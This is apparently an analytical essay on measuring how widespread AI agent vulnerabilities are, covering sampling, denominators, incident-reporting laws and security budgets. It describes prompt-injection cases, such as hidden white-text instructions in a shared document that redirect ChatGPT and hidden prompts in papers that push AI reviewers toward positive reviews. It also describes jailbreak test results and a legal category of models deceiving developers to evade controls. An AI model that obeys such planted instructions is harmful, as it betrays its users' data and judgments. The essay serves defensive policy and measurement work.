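Suppose companies have built 1,000 products on one model, and each is required to keep strangers from extracting customer data. 400 of them never read anything a stranger has written. Another 350 do, but can't send data out without a person's approval. The remaining 250 read strangers' text and can send data out freely. If a persistent attacker can eventually fool the model in all 250, the prevalence of the vulnerability is about 25%.

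If the developer improves the model so that the success rate per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%, attackers will need about ten times as many attempts, but the same 250 products will still have the weakness. If the owners of 100 of those products require approval before any data leaves, prevalence will fall to 15% without any change to the model.

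## How to sample, define and count so that a figure can be generalised

The 25% in the last example was easy to calculate because the example began with a complete list of 1,000 products and their permissions. Nobody has such a list for real AI systems, so anyone who wants to measure prevalence has to build one and test a random sample from it. Suppose a country's financial regulator wants to know how many of its banks' AI agents would reveal one customer's data to somebody else.

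### The population and the list

"Banks' AI agents" is too vague to sample from. A usable definition would be every AI system that a licensed bank offered to customers on 1 March 2027 and that could look up or change account information. This excludes staff assistants and chatbots that only answer questions about opening hours. The regulator also needs a rule for counting systems. An agent that a bank offers on both its website and its app could reasonably count as one system if it has the same model, instructions and permissions in both places.

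The regulator could build its sampling frame from several sources, each with gaps:

- Its register of licensed banks is complete but doesn't list agents, so it would have to ask every bank for an inventory. Banks may forget an agent that one department bought for itself.
- Procurement records show what banks bought but not what they built.
- App stores list banking apps, but somebody has to open each app to see whether it contains an agent.
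- Internet scans find systems that anyone can reach and miss those behind a customer login.

Combining the lists of agents fills some of the gaps in each, and the overlap between two lists can be used to estimate, by capture-recapture, how many agents are on neither.

Building a sampling frame is much harder outside a regulated industry. According to the AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, there is little public data on where organisations deploy agents. For the research behind that page, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 agent tools, which are programs that let an agent do things such as search files or send email. The tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026 and came from public collections of servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The catalogue is a good frame for studying published tools but would be a poor one for deployed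 agents, because one agent may use dozens of tools, some published tools may have no users, and companies keep many of their own tools private.

Even a legal duty to keep a list may not produce a usable sampling frame. California requires its technology department to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to buy. But in 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that nearly 200 state bodies had declared none, which left researchers nothing to sample. A regulator that relies on banks' own inventories should therefore check some of them.

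### How many systems to test

For a simple random sample from a large population, the number of systems needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected prevalence and d is the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. A prevalence of 50% requires the largest sample, so it is the safe assumption when nobody knows the answer. With a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 systems. Halving the margin requires four times as many:

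| Margin of error | Systems needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 |
| 5 points | 385 |
| 2.5 points | 1,537 |
| 1 point | 9,604 |

A population of 10 million systems doesn't need a larger sample than a population of 100,000. Small populations need smaller samples, because the sample covers a large share of the population. If the banks have 1,000 agents in total, a sample of 278 is enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

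The regulator should divide the agents into groups, or strata, and draw at random within each one. The agents' permissions are probably a more important basis for these groups than the size of the bank. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read content from strangers and send information out. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a related rule from Meta, under which an agent may have any two of these properties without human approval but not all three.

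Suppose 100 of the 1,000 agents have all three. A proportional sample of 278 would include only about 28 of them, too few for a precise result about the riskiest group. The regulator could instead test 80 of them and give each one less weight when calculating the overall figure.

### Refusals

Testing a bank's live systems without permission could be illegal, so some banks will refuse unless the regulator can compel them to take part. Suppose the regulator picks 400 agents at random, the owners of 280 agree, and 112 of those fail. The failure rate among the tested agents is 40%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but that margin doesn't account for the 120 agents whose owners refused. The rate among all 400 could be anywhere from 28%, if all of those 120 would have passed, to 58%, if all would have failed.

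Inviting more banks would not narrow that range if the same share refused. The regulator would do better to spend the money persuading the banks that refused, for instance by offering to test at night or on a copy of the system. It should also publish how many refused in each stratum. If nearly all the refusals came from small banks, the results would still be sound for large ones.

### What to decide before the first attack

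Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion from the judge that applies it. Where a law or policy defines the bad behaviour, they treat an expert's ruling on whether a response broke that law or policy as the true standard, and the judge as an imperfect substitute. The regulator should therefore write down the requirement before choosing software to check it. It could create a fictional customer at each bank and require that the agent never reveal the customer's details to anyone not logged in as that customer. Success would then be easy to recognise, and the test would put no real person's data at risk.

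The regulator also needs to set the attackers' access and number of attempts in advance. It might give them an ordinary customer account, no inside information, and 200 attempts at each agent. If they could choose when to stop, they would probably spend longest on the banks they expected to be weak. With these limits, the study would measure the share of agents that fail within 200 attempts by attackers with that access.

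A judge's false alarms do much more damage when each agent faces many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly records a success on 0.5% of failed attempts, and one recorded success is enough to count an agent as vulnerable. After 200 attempts, the chance that a perfectly secure agent counts as vulnerable is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. Experts therefore need to confirm a success before it counts against an agent.

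The date of testing matters because the systems keep changing. Help Net Security reports that seven of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. If testing takes six months, the figure doesn't describe the systems at any one time. Testers should finish within a few weeks if they can, record the version of everything they test, and publish their plan beforehand so that they can't change the definition after seeing the results.

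### When no system fails

Suppose testers examine 300 randomly chosen systems and none fails. Prevalence may not be zero. If it were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 systems without the weakness would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The usual 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which such a lucky draw has exactly a 5% chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 systems the bound is about 1%. A two-sided interval, like those given earlier for Anthropic's perfect scores, would reach 1.2%. Both bounds cover only weaknesses that these attacks could reveal.

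The 300 tests must also be independent tests of whatever the figure describes. Attacking 20 systems 15 times each gives 300 attempts but covers only 20 systems. If no system fails, the upper bound on prevalence is about 14%.

### Products that share a model

Many AI products use the same few models, so they tend to have the same weaknesses. If testers draw individual products at random from a complete list, the ordinary margin of error is still correct for the products on that list. But testers often choose some models or suppliers first and then test several products from each. They may also want the result to hold for products built on models they did not test. In both cases, 35 products built on one model provide much less information than 35 unrelated products.

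Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of products tested for each model. The correlation r is 0 if products with the same model are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of products by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 385 products spread evenly over 11 models:

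| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample | Margin at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 385 | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 143 | 8 points |
| 0.2 | 7.8 | 49 | 14 points |
| 1 | 35 | 11 | about 30 points |

Nobody has published a good estimate of r for AI products. It is probably high for jailbreaks, which depend mainly on the model, and lower for data theft, which also depends on permissions. Testers can estimate it from their own results.

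The best remedy is to test fewer products for each model and cover more models. With a correlation of 0.2, testing five products on each of 77 models would give an effective sample of about 214 and a margin of error of less than 7 percentage points, with the same 385 tests. If fewer than 77 models are in common use, testers could at least spread their sample across suppliers, whose instructions and safeguards differ.

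### Correcting an unbalanced sample

A sample often contains too many systems of one kind, either on purpose or because those systems were easier to reach. Suppose agents make up 10% of a country's AI deployments and chatbots 90%, but agents make up 70% of the systems tested. Suppose also that the failure rate is 80% for agents and 20% for chatbots.

| | Share of sample | Share of deployments | Failure rate |
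|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| Chatbots | 30% | 90% | 20% |

The raw failure rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. Weighting by share of deployments instead gives 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. The raw figure is more than twice as high as it should be, even though the tests were accurate.

Reweighting makes the figure less precise. If the sample had 385 systems, about 115 were chatbots, and those now determine most of the result. The margin of error around the 26% is nearly 7 points, compared with 4 points for a sample of the same size that had the right proportions from the start.

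The correction also depends on knowing the true shares. If agents were 20% of deployments, the corrected figure would be 32%. Reweighting fixes the mix of agents and chatbots, but not bias within either group. If the agents tested came from unusually careless companies, the 80% would still be too high. Publishing the raw results for each group lets readers redo the calculation when better information about the shares becomes available.

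### Choosing a denominator

Even with a perfect sample, the same events can produce very different percentages. Suppose a country's banks run 100 agents throughout a year. Twenty of them have a weakness at some point in the year, and each bank fixes it after 30 days. Those 20 agents serve 50,000 of the banks' 5 million customers. Attackers make 10,000 attempts and succeed in 50 of the year's 10 million sessions.

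| Denominator | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 20 / 100 | 20% | How many agents had the weakness during the year? |
| Users | 50,000 / 5 million | 1% | How many customers relied on an agent that had it? |
| Sessions | 50 / 10 million | 0.0005% | How often does a conversation end in a breach? |
| Attempts | 50 / 10,000 | 0.5% | How often does an attack succeed? |
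| System-days | 600 / 36,500 | 1.6% | What share of agents had the weakness on an average day? |

A regulator deciding how many banks to inspect needs the share of systems that are vulnerable. A consumer group would care more about the share of users affected, and an insurer setting a price would want the share of sessions with a breach, together with the cost of each breach. Engineers comparing two filters need the share of attempts that succeed, provided both filters are tested on the same attacks.

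System-days are the least familiar denominator and probably deserve more use. The gap between 20% and 1.6% comes entirely from how quickly the banks fixed the problem. If they had taken 90 days, the problem would still have affected 20% of systems, but nearly 5% of system-days. Counting system-days also accounts for agents that launched partway through the year and so had less time to go wrong.

Attempts are the hardest to count outside a test. Banks record only the attacks they notice, so a better detector could increase the number of recorded attempts and lower the success rate even if the number of breaches stayed the same.

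### Measuring a trend

To measure change, the regulator has to repeat the study, but attacks, models and the set of banks' agents will all have changed by then. Testing a new sample with the latest attacks shows current prevalence but doesn't explain the difference from last year. The regulator can instead repeat the old attacks on the same systems to measure whether those systems have improved, but the old attacks will gradually become less like the ones real attackers use. Developers can also train against a fixed test, or their systems can improve until it is no longer useful, as happened with the benchmarks that Anthropic and OpenAI retired.

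So it needs both. Suppose 30% of the agents in the 2027 study failed, and the regulator gets these results in 2028:

| Systems tested in 2028 | With the 2027 attacks | With the 2028 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The same agents as in 2027 | 15% | 35% |
| A new sample of all agents | 20% | 45% |

The original agents' failure rate against the old attacks fell from 30% to 15%. Attackers also improved, and their new methods work on 35% of those agents. The wider population does worse on both tests, presumably because agents launched since 2027 are weaker. A headline that failures rose from 30% to 45% would be true, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the original agents had become better at resisting the old attacks.

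Testing the same group of systems each time, known as a panel, also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 190 of 385 systems fail in one year and 170 in the next, a fall of about 5 points. With a separate sample each year, the margin of error for the change would be 7 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. If the same 385 systems were tested both times, and owners fixed 40 while 20 developed the weakness, the margin would be about 4 points, and the fall would be reasonably good evidence of improvement.

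A panel can become unrepresentative because banks that receive their results will fix what the testers found. After a few years, the panel's agents may be the safest in the country. Replacing a quarter of the panel each year would limit this effect, and comparing new members with old ones would show how large it was.

### What incident reporting laws collect

The mandatory reporting laws passed so far cover only rare and extreme events, so they won't replace special studies as a source of prevalence figures for most vulnerabilities.

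The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which the law defines as one of four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that causes death or injury
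- harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as an AI cyberattack, that the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which the governor signed in March 2026, uses the same definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies instead to providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches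 of laws that protect fundamental rights.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | frontier developers | frontier developers | providers of high-risk systems |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours | 24 hours | 2 or 10 days, depending on the harm |
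| Status in December 2026 | in force | starts 1 January 2027 | delayed from August 2026 |

The EU's delay comes from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and incident reporting will presumably start on the same dates. The European Commission released a draft of the reporting form for companies in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

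If a stranger tricked a bank's AI agent into revealing a customer's balance, neither American law would normally require a report, because the harm would be far too small and the duty falls on the model's developer, not the bank. A European bank might have to report a major breach under DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which Help Net Security says allow only four hours for a first notification. But the case would then be grouped with all the sector's other computer failures.

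These laws supply numerators for the incidents they do cover. California's and New York's reporting mechanisms must both ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither law requires the developer to state how many people used the model, how many products contained it or how many sessions it handled.

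California will publish anonymised incident totals every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. If a state's total rose from six incidents to nine while the number of model sessions tripled, incidents per session would halve, but the report would show only the 50% increase in incidents.

The numerators will probably be incomplete too. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. All frontier developers must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face the penalty of up to $1 million for not reporting. Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that some companies have an incentive not to report, that no agreed standards define an AI incident, and that developers of open-weight models can't observe much of what happens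 after people download them. They also argue that a threshold based on computing power misses risks that come from an agent's autonomy and tools.

A change in reporting rules can also create a false trend. In November 2026 a California state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the state does this, its incident totals will rise even if AI systems become no more dangerous. The state could avoid confusion by also publishing totals under the old definition for a few years.

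New York might be able to collect denominators for incident rates without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the office that enforces it consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could ask every large developer, including those with no incidents, for yearly counts of users and sessions. It would know whom to ask because it must already publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. These counts would be enough to calculate incidents per session, but not the share of deployed products with a weakness.

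### Who could run a study

A financial regulator is probably the best candidate for the banking example. It has a complete list of banks and can often require them to cooperate. It may lack people who can attack AI systems, but it could borrow them from a body such as CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute, or hire independent auditors.

California is trying to build a supply of AI auditors. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The November report recommended compulsory independent testing of AI companies' models. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. These plans mainly concern models and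 their developers, but auditors with the same skills could test a random sample of deployed products.

New York has a useful advantage because its AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises many banks. But the office is new and made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). State programmes also face some political risk because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

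Governments use random audits to measure problems that people prefer to hide. The US Internal Revenue Service audits some tax returns at random as well as those it finds suspicious. Audits of suspicious returns uncover more cheating per audit, but only random audits allow a fair estimate of how much tax people underpay. Bug bounties are like the audits of suspicious returns, because researchers look where they expect to find vulnerabilities.

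Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, checks a random sample of claims each year to estimate how much it pays out improperly. If a doctor or hospital doesn't send the records, the claim counts as an error. An AI regulator could likewise count a bank's refusal as an error, which would give banks a reason to cooperate. It should report refusals separately so that nobody mistakes them for successful attacks. Brazil's federal government began choosing towns for anti-corruption audits by public lottery in 2003. A lottery makes it hard for anyone to complain of being singled out or to avoid selection by arrangement.

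### Cost, consent and disclosure

A good study would cost more than a survey, and the main expense would be experts' time. If an expert spent two days on each of 385 systems, the study would need 770 days of work. Automated attacks are cheap. In the scanner study by Erez and colleagues, a scan with a language model as judge cost about $20.

Testers can avoid most of that expert work by scanning every system and having experts examine only a random part of the sample. Suppose the scanner flags 100 of the 385 systems. Experts then examine 40 flagged systems and find the weakness in 36, and examine 40 of the others and find it in 6. This suggests that about 90 of the 100 flagged systems and about 43 of the other 285 are vulnerable, a prevalence of roughly 35%. Using the scanner alone would have given 26%. The experts would have worked 160 days instead of 770, but the margin of error would be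 wider.

The RAISE Act also charges large frontier developers the cost of running the office that supervises them. A bank regulator could similarly split the cost of testing among banks.

Owners have good reasons to hesitate before consenting to a test. An attack on a live agent could expose real customers or interrupt a service, and a bank's contract with its model supplier may forbid such tests. Using fictional accounts or testing an exact copy of the system would reduce the danger. A bank that knows the test date could tighten its settings for a week, so the regulator could agree on a period of two or three months without revealing the day. In the longer run, the regulator could make permission for random testing a condition of using AI agents with customers, and government departments could put the same condition in their contracts with suppliers.

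Publishing results could also help attackers. A report that all three banks in some category failed reveals that each of them is vulnerable. Statistical agencies avoid this by merging or withholding results for very small groups. Testers could do the same. They should also tell owners about the flaws privately, allow time for repairs before publishing, and keep the working attacks secret. An independent auditor could still check the full data, so that the public doesn't have to take the result on trust.

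### A reporting checklist

Anyone who publishes a prevalence figure for an AI vulnerability should state:

- the target population and the dates of testing
- the sampling frame, and which systems it probably misses
- how the testers chose systems, and how many owners they asked, how many refused and how many systems they tested
- the security or safety requirement that counts as broken
- the attackers' access, the number of attempts allowed, and the versions and safeguards tested
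- who or what judged success, and how often experts disagreed
- the numerator and denominator as plain counts
- the results before and after weighting, with the weights
- the margin of error, including any allowance for shared models or suppliers
- for a trend, which systems, attacks and definitions stayed the same
- who paid for the study, and whether they could have stopped its publication

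## Which figures should change a policy or a safety budget

Different decisions need different numbers, so a figure can meet every item on that checklist and still be little help to somebody setting a budget, such as a company worried about weaknesses in its AI agents.

- To decide whether to act at all, the company needs a rough idea of what the weaknesses cost it each year and what a remedy would cost.
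- To decide which weakness to address first, it needs to know how much loss each remedy would prevent for the money.
- To decide whether a remedy worked, it needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

Some decisions don't need a prevalence figure. In *AI Insights*, guidance updated in March 2026, the UK government recommends regular security audits and a budget for training to protect systems against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The guidance doesn't estimate how many systems are vulnerable, but an organisation can reasonably follow it if an audit costs far less than a serious breach.

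### Expected loss

A simple formula combines prevalence with the other numbers that matter:

expected yearly loss = systems × share vulnerable × chance of a successful attack per year × harm

The chance of a successful attack is for a single vulnerable system, and the harm is the average cost of one such attack. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI systems and knows of two flaws. Flaw A lets strangers run up the company's computing bill, and flaw B lets them trick an agent into making payments.

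| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of systems vulnerable | 70% | 2% |
| Vulnerable systems | 700 | 20 |
| Chance of a successful attack on each per year | 1% | 10% |
| Successful attacks per year | 7 | 2 |
| Harm per attack | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $70,000 | $2 million |

A headline would probably lead with the 70%, but flaw B costs nearly 29 times as much.

For a common flaw, better information about attacks and harm is usually more useful than a more precise prevalence figure. Prevalence can't exceed 100%, so even if every system turned out to have flaw A, the expected loss from it would rise only to $100,000. The estimated chance of an attack could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If that chance were 0.1% for flaw B instead of 10%, the expected loss would fall to $20,000 and flaw A would be the bigger problem.

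Averages can also hide the most harmful attacks. NIST advises people who test agents for hijacking to look at the results for each task as well as the overall rate. An agent that rarely sends money to a stranger but often adds a silly line to an email could have the same average as one that does the reverse.

### The loss that a remedy removes

The company shouldn't divide its budget in proportion to the two losses, because a costly problem may have no good remedy. It should compare the remedies:

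| Remedy | Yearly cost | Share of loss removed | Loss removed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit for flaw A | $20,000 | 90% | $63,000 | $43,000 |
| Better filter for flaw B | $300,000 | 10% | $200,000 | −$100,000 |
| Human approval of payments for flaw B | $100,000 | 80% | $1.6 million | $1.5 million |

The spending limit is a better buy than the filter, even though flaw B costs much more. Remedies for the same flaw also overlap. Once people approve payments, only $400,000 of the loss from flaw B remains, so a filter that removed 10% of that would save $40,000.

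A ranking of risks, such as OWASP's, isn't enough to set a budget because it leaves out what each remedy costs and how well it works. The expected loss isn't always the right guide either, since a small company that couldn't survive a $1 million theft might sensibly pay more than the expected loss to prevent one.

### How many known flaws attackers use

The chance of a successful attack is usually the hardest number to find. For ordinary software, people often substitute the share of known flaws that attackers exploit.

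USENIX (2019), a computing association, published a column in which the security researcher Dan Geer estimated how many new exploits become public each year. Geer multiplied five rough numbers:

100 billion new lines of code × 0.04 flaws per line × 1% that are vulnerabilities × 0.5% that attackers weaponise × 50% that become public = 100,000

Geer assumed that 0.5% of vulnerabilities are weaponised, meaning turned into an attack that somebody uses. Data from the company Risk Based Security suggested that 5.8% of very serious vulnerabilities had an exploit or a demonstration that one was possible. Using 5.8% would raise the total to about 1.2 million, but that rate is probably too high here because serious flaws attract more attention and people don't use every exploit they write.

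Geer also cites an argument by Dave Aitel, another security researcher, that there are many vulnerabilities but few people who can weaponise them. If so, the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers exploit should fall as researchers find more.

Recent data fit that prediction. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck first learned of attackers using 495 flaws, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVE records grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited flaws to new records was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023.

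The 1.4% implies about 35,000 new CVE records, but it isn't strictly a share of them because some of the 495 flaws had records from earlier years. Attackers used roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, which is about 0.6% of the number of new records. Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years later.

The share of flaws counted as exploited also depends on the source. For 2025, VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) lists 884 newly exploited flaws, while Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 256 out of more than 48,000 new records. Dividing both by 48,000 gives 1.8% and 0.5%. Hive Pro concludes that 99.5% of the new flaws "were never exploited", but it can only know that nobody had reported an attack yet.

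None of these percentages belongs in the expected loss formula, because they are shares of flaws and the formula needs the chance of an attack on a vulnerable system. The difference is large. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all known exploited flaws appear in attacks on at most 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% affect more than one firm in ten.

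Of the 495 flaws Garrity counted, 28 were in AI products. Attackers used one of them, in the agent-building tool LangFlow, to steal login details and install software to mine cryptocurrency. The 28 were conventional software flaws with CVE numbers, so we can learn little from them about prompt injection. Aitel's argument may not apply to prompt injection either, since an attacker can write the malicious prompt in plain English.

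### A directive based on the exploited share

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) based a policy partly on the share of known vulnerabilities that attackers had used, which it put at less than 4%. It argued that federal agencies should fix these before thousands of others that might never matter. Its compulsory order, *BOD 22-01*, gave agencies two weeks to fix most of the vulnerabilities known to be used in attacks, and six months if the CVE number dated from before 2021.

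The figure supports that order of work. It can't show how much agencies should spend on security, and CISA didn't use it for that. The advice would also be the same if the true share were 1% or 10%. Agencies most needed a list of the exploited flaws, which CISA supplied.

Gaps in the list are therefore a bigger problem than errors in the percentage. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against vulnerable servers it runs as decoys. CISA's list had only 12 of those, according to Garrity. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it benefits from pointing out the gap.

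In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that bases deadlines for fixing flaws on four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. The first three criteria concern the chance of an attack, and the last concerns harm. The share of systems with the flaw isn't a criterion. An agency can make a flaw less urgent by taking the affected system off the internet, even before it repairs the software.

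CISA checked whether the new deadlines were practical. At one large agency, 1% of vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* gives nearly the same numbers as if they described federal agencies in general. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline, and data from one agency can't settle whether they could.

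### Checking whether a measure worked

CyberScoop also cites a Verizon report that found organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. These figures don't show that the earlier directive failed, because it binds only federal agencies and Verizon's figures describe organisations in general. A fairer test would compare federal agencies with similar organisations that the directive doesn't cover.

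A company can run a better test on its own systems. Suppose it randomly chooses 500 of its 1,000 agents, requires human approval for their payments, and tries the same harmless test attack on all 1,000. The attack succeeds against 60 of the agents without the approval step and 15 of those with it. The attack's success rate is 9 percentage points lower with the step, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The company can estimate that approval prevents about three quarters of such attacks, and use that figure to compare remedies. If managers had chosen which agents got the step, they might have picked the riskiest ones, and the step would have looked less effective than it was.

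### Policy arguments that went further than the data

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used a survey of 350 organisations to help justify a voluntary security code for AI. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* lists the survey among its evidence. The survey asked how businesses used AI and what security practices they had, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*. IFF Research, which ran the survey, writes in *DSIT* (2025) that the results revealed a gap between AI use and protective measures, and helped the department argue for more support.

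That was a sensible use of a survey. If many businesses lack basic safeguards, a code that recommends safeguards is worth considering, even when nobody knows how many of their AI systems an attacker could break.

Another government document, DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, makes a weaker argument. It cites the finding that 43% of UK businesses had a cyber attack or breach in a year as evidence of an urgent need for security as companies adopt AI. That figure covers cyber attacks in general, so it supports spending on security but can't show how much of that spending should go to AI systems.

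American politicians based broader claims on a comparison by NIST. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from US companies. In simulated tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

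Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Congressman Darin LaHood hoped they would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

The results were good evidence for a company choosing between those models for an agent, because judge error couldn't easily explain such large gaps. They weren't evidence about foreign AI in general, since CAISI tested only one foreign developer. They were also weak evidence about the DeepSeek app on an official's phone. CAISI ran copies of the models itself rather than testing DeepSeek's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. There may be good reasons to ban the app, such as where it sends data, but those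 need separate evidence.

### If nearly every agent is vulnerable

Prevalence is least useful for setting priorities when almost every system has the weakness. Some security experts think this is already true of prompt injection.

*We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) discusses an attack that the researcher Bargury demonstrated on ChatGPT. Bargury hid 300 words of instructions in a document, in white text too small for a person to notice, and shared the document to the victim's Google Drive. The victim then asked ChatGPT to summarise a meeting. Willison (2025) quotes Schneier's conclusion: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Schneier applies this to any AI that may encounter untrusted data. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) adds that resisting such attacks will take fundamental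 advances in AI science.

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff concludes that a company that buys an automated red-teaming test learns very little from a list of successful attacks, because the tools find such attacks on practically any current model.

If Schneier is right, close to 100% of agents that read outside text are vulnerable, so that figure can't help a company rank them. The company should look instead at what each agent is permitted to do, what data it can reach and how much an attack would cost, which FAR.AI has estimated for several models. For example, an attacker could fool both an agent that summarises public news and one that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices, but only the second could lose the company money directly. Requiring approval for the second agent's payments would do more good than testing both agents again.

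A prevalence figure is more informative if the definition of the weakness includes the system's permissions. In the earlier example of products built on one model, 25% could leak customer data to a stranger. A regulator can use that figure as a starting point, unlike the claim that "nearly all language models can be fooled."

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Rescorla also gives a case where this fails, in which researchers hid instructions in scientific papers telling AI reviewers to give a positive review. The harm there is the review itself, so restricting what else the reviewer can do doesn't help. For such products, the rate at which the model resists attacks still matters a great deal.

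### Whether a 99% defence is worth having

Willison (2025) disagrees with people who sell or build defences, who often argue that a measure which stops 99% of attacks is worthwhile because no security measure is perfect. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which programmers can prevent completely with parameterised queries that keep a user's data separate from the commands. If a programmer makes a mistake, fixing it restores full protection. Willison argues that if this defence worked only 99% of the time, no online service that used SQL databases would be safe.

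The argument is strongest against attackers who can retry, since a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 independent attempts.

But nobody has an equivalent of parameterised queries for prompt injection in current models. A company that has already limited its agents' permissions still has to decide whether to add a 99% filter. Schneier left room for partial measures in an earlier essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*, where he expected defences to be piecemeal but improving and suggested using access controls as well.

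How much a filter helps depends largely on whether failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and blocks the attacker for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens:

chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | No failures noticed | 2% of failures noticed | 20% of failures noticed |
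|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 85% | 36% |
| 1% | 100% | 34% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 5% | 0.5% |

If the company never notices failed attempts, even a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts only delays a patient attacker. If it notices one failure in five, cutting the success rate per attempt from 10% to 1% reduces the attacker's chance of succeeding before being noticed from 36% to 5%. Delay can still help, because some attackers will give up or choose an easier target. Rescorla similarly argues that large platforms could greatly reduce the number of AI-generated sexual images by making them harder to produce, even though some people would use other tools.

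The table assumes that attackers practise only on their victim. But an attacker who buys the same product can test attacks privately and use only the best one, so the victim has few failures to notice. Willison's argument is therefore more persuasive for widely sold products and valuable targets. A 99% filter is a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks, but not a good reason to let an agent make large payments without approval.

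### When better data is worth buying

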